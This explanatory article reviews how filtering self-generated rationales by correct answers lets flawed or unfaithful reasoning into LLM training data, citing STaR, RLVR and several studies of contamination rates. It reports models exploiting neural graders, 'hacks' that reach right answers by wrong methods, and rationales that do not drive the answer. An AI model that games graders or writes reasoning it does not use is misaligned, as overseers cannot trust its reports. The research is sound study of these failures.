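# Can Publication-Bias Tests Detect Flawed Reasoning in Self-Training Data Filtered by Correct Answers?

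## How does filtering by answers put flawed reasoning into training data?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. On a hard question, most current models write out some reasoning, usually called a *rationale* or *chain of thought*, before they give an answer. Developers use a model's own rationales to teach it to reason better. They give the model questions with known answers, let it make many attempts, and train it further on the rationales that pass an *outcome filter*, which keeps only those whose final answer matches the reference answer.

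An outcome filter is easy to run because a computer can compare two numbers far more easily than it can check a page of algebra. But the filter doesn't check the reasoning, so a rationale with a wrong step enters the training data whenever its answer is right. Similarly, journals in medicine and psychology tend to choose studies for their results, and statisticians who pool published studies have developed a family of tests to detect the resulting distortion. Whether those tests could also reveal bad reasoning in a filtered training set depends first on what the filter lets through.

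### The Self-Taught Reasoner

The best-known early version of the method comes from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They started with GPT-J, a model of six billion parameters (small by present standards), and with questions that had answers but no worked reasoning. One source was CommonsenseQA, with 9,741 training questions about everyday life and five options for each. A round of training on it goes like this:

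1. Show the model ten questions with worked rationales, then a new question, and let it write a rationale and an answer.
2. Keep the rationale if the answer matches the reference answer.
3. Fine-tune the model on the kept set, which means continuing its training on those texts so that it becomes more likely to write similar ones. Each round starts again from the original GPT-J, to limit overfitting.
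4. Use the tuned model to write fresh rationales for the questions, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

Zelikman and colleagues state their assumption that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. After training with STaR, GPT-J answered 68.8% of held-out CommonsenseQA questions correctly, compared with 36.6% when it only imitated worked examples and 60.0% after training on answers without rationales.

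In this loop, however, a question that the model never gets right contributes nothing to training. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step they call rationalization. They show the model the correct answer as a hint, ask for a rationale that leads to it, and keep the rationale if it ends in that answer. They delete the hint before training, so the text reads as if the model had solved the question unaided. Accuracy rose to 72.5%, and the share of training questions in use rose from about 70% to about 87%. The outcome filter does little to screen out flawed reasoning in this step, since the model can copy the answer from the hint regardless of the reasoning it writes.

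*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) uses a related method, in which a separate model writes reasoning for pairs of questions and answers. A piece of reasoning is kept only if the model being trained produces the correct answer when given the question and that reasoning. This test is stricter than matching a hint, although reasoning that simply states the answer could presumably pass too.

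An appendix to *STaR* (2022) shows some rationales that passed the filter with correct answers but poor reasoning. Asked where a small dog is likely to be barking up, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and answered "tree". In another question, Billy is waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model gave reasons for the airport but then chose the train station, which was the reference answer. That example comes from runs whose training included hinted questions, and the model had apparently learned that the hint was always right. If it had answered "airport", as its reasoning implied, the filter would have discarded the attempt.

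### Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning

STaR took one attempt per question. The common practice now is *rejection sampling*, which means taking several attempts at each question, discarding those with wrong answers, and fine-tuning on the rest. Ni, Inala and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions*, did this with short programs, keeping those that produced the expected number when run. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, describe the method as widely adopted and point out that it leaves in solutions with incorrect intermediate steps.

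Getting different attempts from a model requires some randomness in its choice of words, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. Zelikman and colleagues avoided high temperatures because, in their experience, a high temperature "substantially increases the likelihood of a correct answer despite incorrect reasoning".

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same signal without a separate data set. An automatic check accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) defines the objective as reinforcing any reasoning trace that yields a correct answer.

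*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a training algorithm in which the model makes 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, which sets how hard training pushes the model toward it. The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let p be the share of attempts that are correct. (DeepSeek-AI also rewarded correct formatting, which cancels out if every attempt earns it.) Every correct attempt then has the same advantage, √((1 − p)/p), whether or not its reasoning is sound. This advantage is 1 when half the attempts succeed and about 3.9 when only one of the 16 does, so a flawed attempt that reaches the correct answer by luck gets an unusually strong push if the model otherwise fails the question.

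Fine-tuning on a kept set and RLVR train a model in similar ways. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that training on successful attempts alone moves the model in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, with rewards of 1 and 0. The two updates differ only in size, by a factor equal to the share of attempts that succeeded. DeepSeek-AI's algorithm differs a little more because it also pushes the model away from failed attempts.

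DeepSeek-AI used both methods in turn. After a stage of reinforcement learning, it sampled several responses per question and kept only the correct ones, collecting about 600,000 reasoning samples. Where a simple rule could not grade an answer, a second model compared it with the reference answer and was instructed to consider the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Further filters improved legibility by removing mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code. DeepSeek-AI then used the samples to train DeepSeek-R1 and six smaller models. For the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, it avoided neural graders, including graders of individual steps, because it had seen models learn to exploit them. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo were trained in much the same way.

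Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025) released *Nemotron-Math*, a public data set of 7.5 million rationales by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for training other models. They sampled eight solutions per question in each of six settings and discarded every solution that missed the expected answer. Where the source forum gave no answer, or none of 16 careful attempts by the model matched the forum's answer, they used the majority answer from those attempts instead. Their manual inspection suggests that the replaced answers were mostly noisy or incomplete, so this probably improved the data. But if most attempts at such a question reach the same wrong answer, the filter keeps solutions with that answer and discards correct ones.

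Some developers do more than check whether each answer is correct. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents in the physical world, describes rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning, with a preference for questions on which the retained attempts agree, to screen out lucky guesses. This preference should help against scattered guessing, but much less against a faulty shortcut that leads every attempt to the same right answer.

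Some developers skip the filter. *K2-Horizon* (2026) left most of its synthetic pre-training data unverified, arguing that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens (word fragments) of valid steps, and that the few bad steps are ordinary noise. Such data may well contain more flawed rationales, but because no one selected them by result, a test for selection would have no selection to detect.

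### Flawed, unfaithful and untidy rationales

"Bad reasoning" can mean several things, which need to be treated separately. An example question is "What is the area of a rectangle with sides 3 and 6?", whose answer is 18.

A *flawed* rationale has an invalid, missing or unjustified step that the conclusion needs. Suppose the model adds the four sides, 3 + 6 + 3 + 6, and reports the total, 18, as the area. It has computed the perimeter, which for this rectangle happens to equal the area.

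An *unfaithful* rationale does not reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, if a stray note in the prompt gives the answer as 18, the model may copy that number and then write, without mentioning the note, that area is length times width and 3 × 6 = 18. Every step in that rationale is valid. Zelikman and colleagues worried that a model could settle on an answer immediately and then write a justification for it in this way.

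A rationale can also be sound despite a harmless slip. The model wrongly writes that the perimeter is 16, then multiplies 3 by 6. The multiplication doesn't use the perimeter, so the argument for 18 is still valid.

All of these pass the outcome filter. The *contamination rate* is the share of kept examples whose rationales are flawed. Valid but unfaithful rationales and rationales with harmless slips don't count as flawed, so a checker that flags every false sentence will overstate the rate.

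### How much gets through

A simple model of the filter treats the attempts at a question as a mixture. A share s of them is sound and always succeeds. The remaining 1 − s are flawed, and each succeeds with probability g, whether by guessing, by recalling the answer or through errors that cancel. Then

pass rate = s + (1 − s)g

contamination rate = (1 − s)g / [s + (1 − s)g]

Suppose 30% of attempts are sound (s = 0.3) and 25% of flawed attempts pass the filter (g = 0.25). Out of 1,000 attempts, all 300 sound ones pass, along with 175 of the 700 flawed ones. The pass rate is 0.475, and 175 of the 475 kept rationales are flawed, a contamination rate of 37%. The filter helps a good deal, since 70% of the attempts were flawed before it. It multiplies the ratio of flawed to sound rationales by g. STaR's assumption that correct answers go with better reasoning is therefore right on average whenever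 g is below 1, but we can't infer from it how many flawed rationales remain.

The value of g depends heavily on the kind of question. Zelikman and colleagues found that in column addition a wrong calculation was extremely likely to give a wrong sum, so g was close to zero. On CommonsenseQA, blind guessing succeeds about 20% of the time, and simple word association about 30%. A coin flip answers a yes-or-no question correctly 50% of the time. The table shows the contamination rate for several combinations.

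| Share of sound attempts (s) | g = 0.01 | g = 0.2 | g = 0.25 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2% | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 32% | 37% | 54% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 79% | 83% | 90% |

Hard questions leave a larger share of flawed rationales in the filtered data. If the model reasons soundly only one time in twenty, even a 1% chance that flawed reasoning reaches the correct answer makes about a sixth of the kept rationales flawed. Pipelines often favor hard questions on purpose because easy ones teach the model little. Du and colleagues removed every question that gpt-oss-120b solved in more than 80% of its low-effort attempts. With g held fixed, this removes the questions with the cleanest rationales, although g may be small in their data because their questions mostly require a specific number or expression. In rationalization, where the model is shown the answer, g is close to 1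 and the contamination rate approaches 1 − s, as if there were no filter.

The result also depends heavily on how often flawed attempts reach the correct answer, which the filter does not record. STaR without rationalization ended up training on 69.7% of the CommonsenseQA questions. If that share is used as the pass rate, the formula implies that about 11% of the kept rationales were flawed if flawed attempts succeeded 20% of the time, and about 19% if they succeeded 30% of the time.

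The model doesn't account for sound attempts that fail because the reference answer is wrong or debatable (as with Billy and the airport) or because the checker misreads the answer. The terminology can also be confusing. Li and Zhang (2026), in *K-STaR*, call flawed rationales with correct answers "false positives", and Bansal and colleagues call the contamination rate the "false positive rate". In statistics, "false positive rate" normally means the chance that a bad case passes the test, which is g.

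### Publication bias and the file drawer

Scientific journals also filter what they publish. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the effect did not exist, and by convention a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. Suppose researchers test 100 drugs, of which 30 work, and for simplicity every trial of a working drug comes out significant. About 5% of the 70 useless drugs, or three to four, will also reach significance by chance. If journals print only significant results, readers see 33 or 34 successes, about a tenth of them false, and none of the other trials. *Publication bias* is the distortion of a literature that occurs when a study's publication depends on its results. The *file drawer* is the set of unpublished studies, which are hidden from meta-analysts, the researchers who pool the results of many studies.

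The calculation is the same as for rationales, with 0.05 in place of g. The outcome filter plays the role of the journal, and the discarded set is the file drawer. Meta-analysts' tests need only the published results, because they look for traces that selection leaves in them. Similarly, someone who downloads Nemotron-Math has 7.5 million successes and no failures, and can read only a tiny sample. A test that worked from simple statistics of the kept set would save a lot of checking. However, unlike the 5%, which is set by convention, g is not chosen by anyone and varies with the question and the model.

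## How often does a correct answer rest on flawed reasoning, and why?

Measuring the contamination rate requires checking the reasoning itself. Researchers have done this since at least 2022, usually on small samples and in mathematics, and have found rates from 3.5% to about 90%. Much of that spread comes from the choice of questions and models, and a good part of the rest comes from the rules for what counts as a flaw.

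### Counts on models up to 2025

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, made the most careful large count of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning. It covers solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (high-school competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (which go up to olympiad level). Three readers with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the earliest wrong step in each solution, and up to two more joined if the three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three readers agreed. Among the remaining 1,700 solutions with correct answers, the share with flawed reasoning rose from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

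Discarding the solutions that readers couldn't agree on probably made these rates too low. Three readers could pass a solution as sound by agreeing that it had no error, but to mark it as flawed they had to agree on which step was the first wrong one. Among the remaining Omni-MATH solutions, the first three readers had agreed on 80% of the sound ones but only 48% of the flawed ones, most of which also had wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues also sampled from both strong and weak models, so their figures don't describe the kept set of any single model.

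Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also relied on human readers, but let them overlook minor slips that did not affect the answer. They compared general-purpose Llama 3 models with Qwen2.5-Math models, which Alibaba had specialized for mathematics. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning again rose with difficulty. On problems from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, this share was higher for the Llama models. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a Llama model with 70 billion, which tended to skip the work. One of the Llama solutions has seven headed steps, such as deriving a formula and then simplifying it, but contains no formula and still ends with the correct answer, 245.

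In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four annotators judged solutions with correct answers from two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. One version was trained with a reward for correct answers alone, as in RLVR, and 38% of its correct answers (152 of 403) rested on flawed reasoning. The other was trained with a reward for the reasoning. The table below pools the results for both versions.

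Outside mathematics, Ho, Schmid and Yun read 170 rationales that a 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT wrote for multiple-choice questions about calendar dates, taken from the Date Understanding dataset. All 170 reached the correct answer, but 47 had wrong or misleading steps (*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, 2022).

In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) tested Llama-2 7B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. The model answered correctly in 59% of its attempts, but only 19% of those correct attempts had a valid rationale. GPT-4 judged the rationales using the relevant facts, and its agreement with the researchers' own labels was decent but not excellent (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers examined 100 StrategyQA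 rationales that GPT-4 had rejected, only three had no errors, so overly harsh judging can't explain much of the low rate of valid rationales.

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, read ten solutions to MATH problems in which Pythia-12B, a weak model, reached the correct answer, and found wrong reasoning in nine. In one, about two cyclists riding toward each other, the model made up a distance of 10 miles, wrote 10 = 4x, and concluded that x = 5. With only ten solutions, the true share with wrong reasoning could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Yona and colleagues contrast this with a check by Brown and colleagues (2024), who read 105 correct answers by Llama-3-8B on GSM8K and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them.

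Bansal and colleagues read 50 solutions from each of two Gemma 2 models. The differences they report between the models could have arisen by chance in samples this small, although a similar trend appeared when Gemini 1.5 Pro rated 500 solutions.

| Questions | Who wrote the solutions | Who judged them | Flawed share of correct answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12 open models | 3–5 experts each, 200 solutions | 3.5% | Zheng and colleagues |
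| MATH | 12 open models | same, 500 solutions | 18.8% | Zheng and colleagues |
| OlympiadBench | 12 open models | same, 500 solutions | 32.2% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Omni-MATH | 12 open models | same, 500 solutions | 51.8% | Zheng and colleagues |
| MATH | two Qwen3-4B models | annotators, 316 solutions | 14% | Mang and colleagues |
| AIME 2024 | two Qwen3-4B models | annotators, 71 solutions | 41% | Mang and colleagues |
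| AMC 2023 (a competition below the AIME) | two Qwen3-4B models | annotators, 236 solutions | 45% | Mang and colleagues |
| OlympiadBench | two Qwen3-4B models | annotators, 236 solutions | 53% | Mang and colleagues |
| MATH, AIME, Omni-MATH | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math | annotators | rises with difficulty, higher for Llama | Wang and colleagues |
| MATH | Gemma2-9B and 27B | the researchers, 50 solutions each | 7 points higher for 9B | Bansal and colleagues |
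| GSM8K | Gemma2-9B and 27B | the researchers | 2 points higher for 9B | Bansal and colleagues |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | the researchers, 105 solutions | under 10% | Brown and colleagues |
| MATH | Pythia-12B | the researchers, 10 solutions | 90% | Yona and colleagues |
| Date Understanding | InstructGPT 175B | the researchers, 170 solutions | 28% | Ho and colleagues |
| StrategyQA | Llama-2 7B | GPT-4 with supporting facts | 81% | Kawabata and Sugawara |

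### Counts on 2026 models

These models are all old now. Newer ones make far fewer mistakes on GSM8K or MATH, but on the harder questions researchers give them, correct answers still often rest on flawed reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) covers 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to olympiad problems and expert-level science questions. Experts with PhDs labeled the solutions blind. The paper calls a shortcut that gets the right answer by a wrong method a "hack". The expert-confirmed hack rate was 45.9% in mathematics and 26.5% in physics. An automatic auditor had estimated rates of 31% in mathematics, about 13% in physics and about 21% in chemistry. Correcting those estimates against the experts' labels raised them to about 37%, 22% and 38%, respectively.

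*Reasoning Jury* (2026) gives a lower figure. It used a panel of models to judge solutions to the 2026 AIME by Nemotron-3-Super, an Nvidia model that got 80% of its answers right. The panel found an average of 0.17 fatal defects per correct solution and 2.31 per wrong one, so at most 17% of the correct solutions contained a fatal defect. But it also found an average of 0.99 defects of any kind per correct solution, so a stricter rule that counted lesser defects could have produced a much higher rate from the same solutions.

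### What counts as a flaw

The rule for calling reasoning flawed can greatly change the measured rate. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) counts a correct answer as flawed if its reasoning scores below 0.8 on the paper's own scale, and 59% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers on GSM8K did. Brown and colleagues had read correct answers by the same model, or a close variant, to questions from the same data set, and rejected fewer than 10%. The strongest of the three models in the 2026 paper had the highest share of flawed answers, possibly because it wrote more and so had more chances to make a scorable error. If so, the rate partly reflects length, which makes it a poor measure of whether the reasoning is sound.

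*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives another rule for annotating solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Annotators mark the earliest false statement, even if it is irrelevant or the model later corrects it, but they do not mark incomplete justification. The contamination rate should do almost the reverse, leaving out harmless slips and counting missing steps that the conclusion needs. Suppose a model tests a formula for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that it holds for every n. If the formula is true, the solution contains no false statement and passes, even though it does not prove the formula.

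Long rationales often contain harmless errors. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traces which steps in a rationale feed into which others. In DeepSeek-R1's solutions to AIME problems, about 89% of the errors played no part in deriving the final answer, and the figure barely changed when a different model did the tracing. A count of every error in these solutions would therefore consist mostly of harmless ones.

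Zheng and colleagues' rule is closer to the definition of a flawed rationale, because it covers missing justifications that affect a solution's validity as well as wrong calculations. It may still count some harmless slips as flaws. Their comparison between data sets is more reliable than any single rate, because the same kind of reader applied the same rule throughout.

### Difficulty, answer format and the strength of the model

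The simple mixture model predicts that a larger share of correct answers rest on flawed reasoning when questions are harder, and Zheng and colleagues found this for every model they tested. No model was much worse than the rest. Mang and colleagues' labels follow the pattern less closely. MATH has by far the lowest rate and OlympiadBench the highest, but the AMC rate is slightly above that of the harder AIME, which has a small sample.

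A stronger model is less likely to reach correct answers through flawed reasoning only if the questions are easier for it. The 2026 models are far more capable than Pythia-12B, but both were working near or beyond the limit of what they could solve with sound reasoning, Pythia-12B on MATH and the 2026 models on olympiad problems.

Sampling more attempts per problem also raises the share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-72B many attempts at each AIME problem and scored the results by pass@N and best-of-N. Under pass@N, a problem counts as solved if any of the N attempts gives the right answer. Under best-of-N, a separate model picks one attempt, and only that one counts. Many more problems counted as solved under pass@N, but the gap shrank a good deal once human readers removed the flawed solutions, so a large part of the gain from extra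 attempts came from correct answers with flawed reasoning. Rejection sampling collects data in the same way as pass@N and is exposed to the same problem.

The answer format affects how often flawed reasoning leads to a correct answer. *ReasoningFlow* reports that, for several models, errors that did not carry through to the answer were much more common on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice graduate-level science questions, than on AIME problems. A model can misdescribe a molecule and still pick the right option from a short list. Kawabata and Sugawara argue that flawed reasoning rarely gives the right result on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, but that StrategyQA leaves much more room for it. Models can also guess correctly on MATH, which has no answer options. Yona and colleagues point out that its correct answers cluster on a fairly small set of common values, so a model that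 guesses often enough will get many of them right.

### How flawed reasoning reaches the right answer

Mang and colleagues sorted the flawed solutions from the version of Qwen3-4B that had trained on correct answers alone into six types of failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the list of types, and the annotators checked and revised it against the solutions.

| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, in a problem where x turns out to be 2 |
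| Numerical coincidence | 22 | "Canceling" the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Checking three cases and declaring a rule for all numbers |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writing the correct value after confused work that doesn't lead to it |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Treating a triangle as equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the largest area |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x |

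In three of these types (neglected preconditions, overgeneralization and unverified assumptions), which account for 73 of the 131 cases, the model has usually found something true but failed to justify it. This may be common in competition problems because they tend to have neat answers, so a solver who assumes the symmetrical case or trusts a pattern will often be right. How bad such a rationale is as training data depends on what the model is meant to learn. A missing check for x = 0 may be tolerable if the goal is correct final answers, but a model that learns to skip such checks will eventually encounter a problem that needs one.

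The outcome irrelevance category includes both flawed reasoning and harmless slips. In the table's example, the conclusion needs the value of x, so the rationale is flawed. But Mang and colleagues also included a solution whose argument was complete and correct, and whose only error was a wrong coordinate in an optional check at the end. This suggests that their rates are slightly too high as contamination rates.

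Coincidentally correct answers often result from the structure of the question. In one problem, each round reflects a point in one axis, moves it up by 2, and reflects it in the other axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model mistook each of the three moves for a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Two rounds return any point to where it was, so undoing any even number of rounds gives the right answer. Competition questions that ask for a sum can also produce such coincidences. Mang and colleagues describe a wrong probability of 9/20 where the right one is 7/22. The question asks for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 in both cases.

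Miracle steps are harder to explain, because the written reasoning doesn't lead to the answer. To find out where the answer might come from, Mang and colleagues had the model give its top 64 candidates for the final answer without writing any reasoning. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the data set. On the AIME, 64 different blind guesses would include it about 6% of the time. The candidates included the correct answer for 83% of problems on which the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems with other types of flaw.

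They think memorization is a likely contributor. The question and its answer appeared in the model's early training data, so when the model fails to work the problem out, it gives the memorized answer. They find three other explanations less convincing because the problems were not easy for this model, the range of possible answers was too large for blind guessing, and recall was about as good on OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas or functions, as on the AIME. They describe the link to memorization only as a correlation.

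The printed candidates suggest that the model was at least partly making educated guesses. For the AIME problem whose answer is 468, 12 of the 13 candidates shown are multiples of 13, and the problem is about a triangle whose circumscribed circle has radius 13. Remembering the answer would not explain why the model also listed 312, 208 and 338. It seems more likely that the model could tell roughly what form the answer would take, and 468 was one of several values that fit. The comparison between 83% and 63% is also fragile, since the taxonomy contains only 21 miracle-step solutions. Whether by memory or by guessing, the model could often produce the correct answer before writing any reasoning.

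Mang and colleagues then tried stronger models on 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Human annotators judged one solution per model to each question and found flawed reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers by GPT-5, 8 of 27 by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 by Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 by o4-mini. The solutions by o4-mini were so terse that the annotators sometimes struggled to judge them. Because the questions were chosen for producing correct answers from flawed reasoning, these figures are weak evidence of how often the models do this in general. They do suggest that when one model reaches the correct answer to a question through flawed reasoning, other models tend to do the same, including much stronger ones.

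### How large g can be

The probability that a flawed attempt succeeds, g, follows from a contamination rate if the pass rate is also known. Call the contamination rate c and the pass rate P. Out of all attempts, a share cP are flawed but pass the filter. If every failed attempt is flawed as well, then

g = cP / (cP + 1 − P)

On Date Understanding, InstructGPT answered 170 of 258 questions correctly, 47 of them with flawed rationales, and got 88 wrong. Counting all 88 wrong answers as flawed reasoning gives a g of 47/135, or 35%, about twice the 17% expected from random guessing. On StrategyQA the same calculation gives 54%, only slightly better than a coin flip. The true g is higher if some attempts fail despite sound reasoning.

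*GRACE* (2026) directly reports something close to g for questions that come with a text to reason from. Of the rationales with at least one step that departed from the text, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. In some of these, the model had relied on remembered facts that happened to be right. In others, it had made a mistake and then corrected it. A corrected mistake doesn't make a rationale flawed, so g was probably lower than 49.5%.

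There is no such estimate for Zheng and colleagues' data, because they fixed the numbers of right and wrong answers themselves. But suppose, for illustration, that the models had passed 90% of the time on GSM8K and 30% on Omni-MATH. Then g would be about 24% on GSM8K and 18% on Omni-MATH, even though the contamination rates are 3.5% and 51.8%. GSM8K's contamination rate can be low simply because few attempts at it are flawed, so the low rate is not evidence that flawed reasoning seldom reaches a correct answer.

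Even within one data set, g must vary widely. It is high when the model remembers the answer or can guess it from the numbers given, and when many different mistakes lead to the same answer, as in the reflection problem. It is low for most long calculations. If 30% of attempts are sound on each of two questions, and g is 2% on the first and 60% on the second, the pass rates are 31% and 72%, and the contamination rates are 4% and 58%. The second question looks easier and adds more than twice as many rationales to the kept set, but most of them are flawed.

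## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Readers can check every step of a rationale to see whether the argument holds, but this doesn't show whether the model used it. For example, a model might copy 18 from a stray note and then write the valid derivation 3 × 6 = 18. This rationale is unfaithful, but it may be decent training data because the derivation is correct. However, a model that trains on many such texts may learn to write reasoning that it doesn't use, and readers could then infer little about the answer from the quality of the reasoning.

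To test whether the written reasoning produces the answer, researchers mostly cut a rationale short, delete steps from it or change the prompt, and see whether the answer changes.

### Two measures of whether reasoning matters

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, defined two measures and tracked them through RLVR.

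*Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its rationale. Take a rationale of T tokens that ends in the answer y. Cut it after the first k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record p_k, the probability it gives to y. Then compare each p_k with p_T, the probability after the full rationale, and average the differences:

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

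JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions, applied here to the two outcomes "y" and "not y". With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 when each distribution is certain of a different outcome. For example, a model might give its answer a probability of 90% after the full rationale. If it already gave 90% at every earlier point, CIR is 0. If it gave 10% for the first four-fifths of the rationale and 90% after that, CIR is 0.8 × 0.53, or about 0.42, where 0.53 is the divergence between the 10% and 90% predictions.

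*Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR) measures whether the rationale determines an answer by itself. Delete the answer y from the rationale t to get t′. Give t′ to a second model, the verifier, once with the question q and once without it, and tell it to follow the reasoning exactly. Writing ŷ for the verifier's answer,

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

A vague rationale scores 0 because the verifier can't derive the answer from it without the question. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and a second verifier gave nearly the same scores. They call SR permissive because a rationale can score 1 without containing every necessary step.

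Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is sound. The rationale that adds 3 + 6 + 3 + 6 to find the rectangle's "area" has an SR of 1, because a verifier reaches 18 from it with or without the question. Its CIR is also high if the model needed the sum to reach 18. The valid rationale that the model wrote after copying the note also has an SR of 1, but its CIR is near 0 because the model would answer 18 wherever the rationale was cut off.

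### How RLVR changed the two measures

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and a Llama model (3 billion) on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded puzzles and exercises. They trained on each task separately, with 20,000 examples, and rewarded only the answer.

Yu and colleagues selected the tasks using the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. For that model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which they interpret as the model having effectively settled on its answer before writing the rationale. On small sudoku puzzles, the model wrote only that it would deduce the missing numbers from the rules. On another number puzzle, the Llama model ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model did better on SR, but its CIR also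 stayed near zero on some tasks.

Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on most tasks with smaller gains. The 50-point threshold is only a rough guide, because both measures also rose in a separate run on the hardest level of MATH, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. In that run, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

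The most convincing evidence that some of this reasoning did not affect the answer comes from a second set of training runs, in which the model had to answer without writing any reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was about 5 points less accurate on average than the model trained to answer directly, while on the other tasks the model trained to reason was 18 points more accurate. When the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, sound and flawed rationales pass the outcome filter at the same rate, so filtering doesn't increase the share of sound ones.

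A little supervised training beforehand raised both CIR and SR substantially. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures were near zero and first fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning, without final answers, from o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and below 0.1 with no examples. Final accuracy also improved. Because the examples come from a stronger model, this method isn't pure self-training. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures, without outside examples and with little change in accuracy.

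Higher scores don't guarantee better logic. In one rationale, a model rewarded for SR counts ten swaps for each of two patterns, then concludes that the minimum is −1 because the counts are equal. A stronger example comes from the MATH run, in a rationale that Yu and colleagues present as clearer and more detailed than the model's early work. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trained model instead describes a triangle with two corners outside the region and calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5, so an outcome filter would keep the rationale.

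### Rationales written with the answer in view

In RLVR, a model may or may not determine its answer before it starts to reason, but in STaR's rationalization step, the prompt always gives it the answer first.

In *ReGenesis*, Peng, Xia and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the benefit of such hints while making the model less likely to work backward from the answer. Their model adapts a general piece of advice to the question, turns that into an outline, and then follows the outline to write a solution. If every unaided attempt at a question fails, the model sees the correct answer during the first two steps but not the third. Few questions depended on these hints, which raised the share of training questions in use from 96.2% to 99.4%.

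To test this choice, they gave hints on every question in GSM8K's training set and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the resulting rationales. Accuracy on GSM8K's test questions was 75.7% when the hints stopped after the outline and 73.7% when they continued into the solution. Stopping after the outline also gave higher accuracy on five of six other data sets, mostly by small margins, and lower accuracy on the sixth. Peng and colleagues conclude that the fully hinted rationales were of lower quality. That is plausible, but the comparison measures the trained models' accuracy, not the rationales themselves, and an outline written with the answer available can still carry the answer into the solution.

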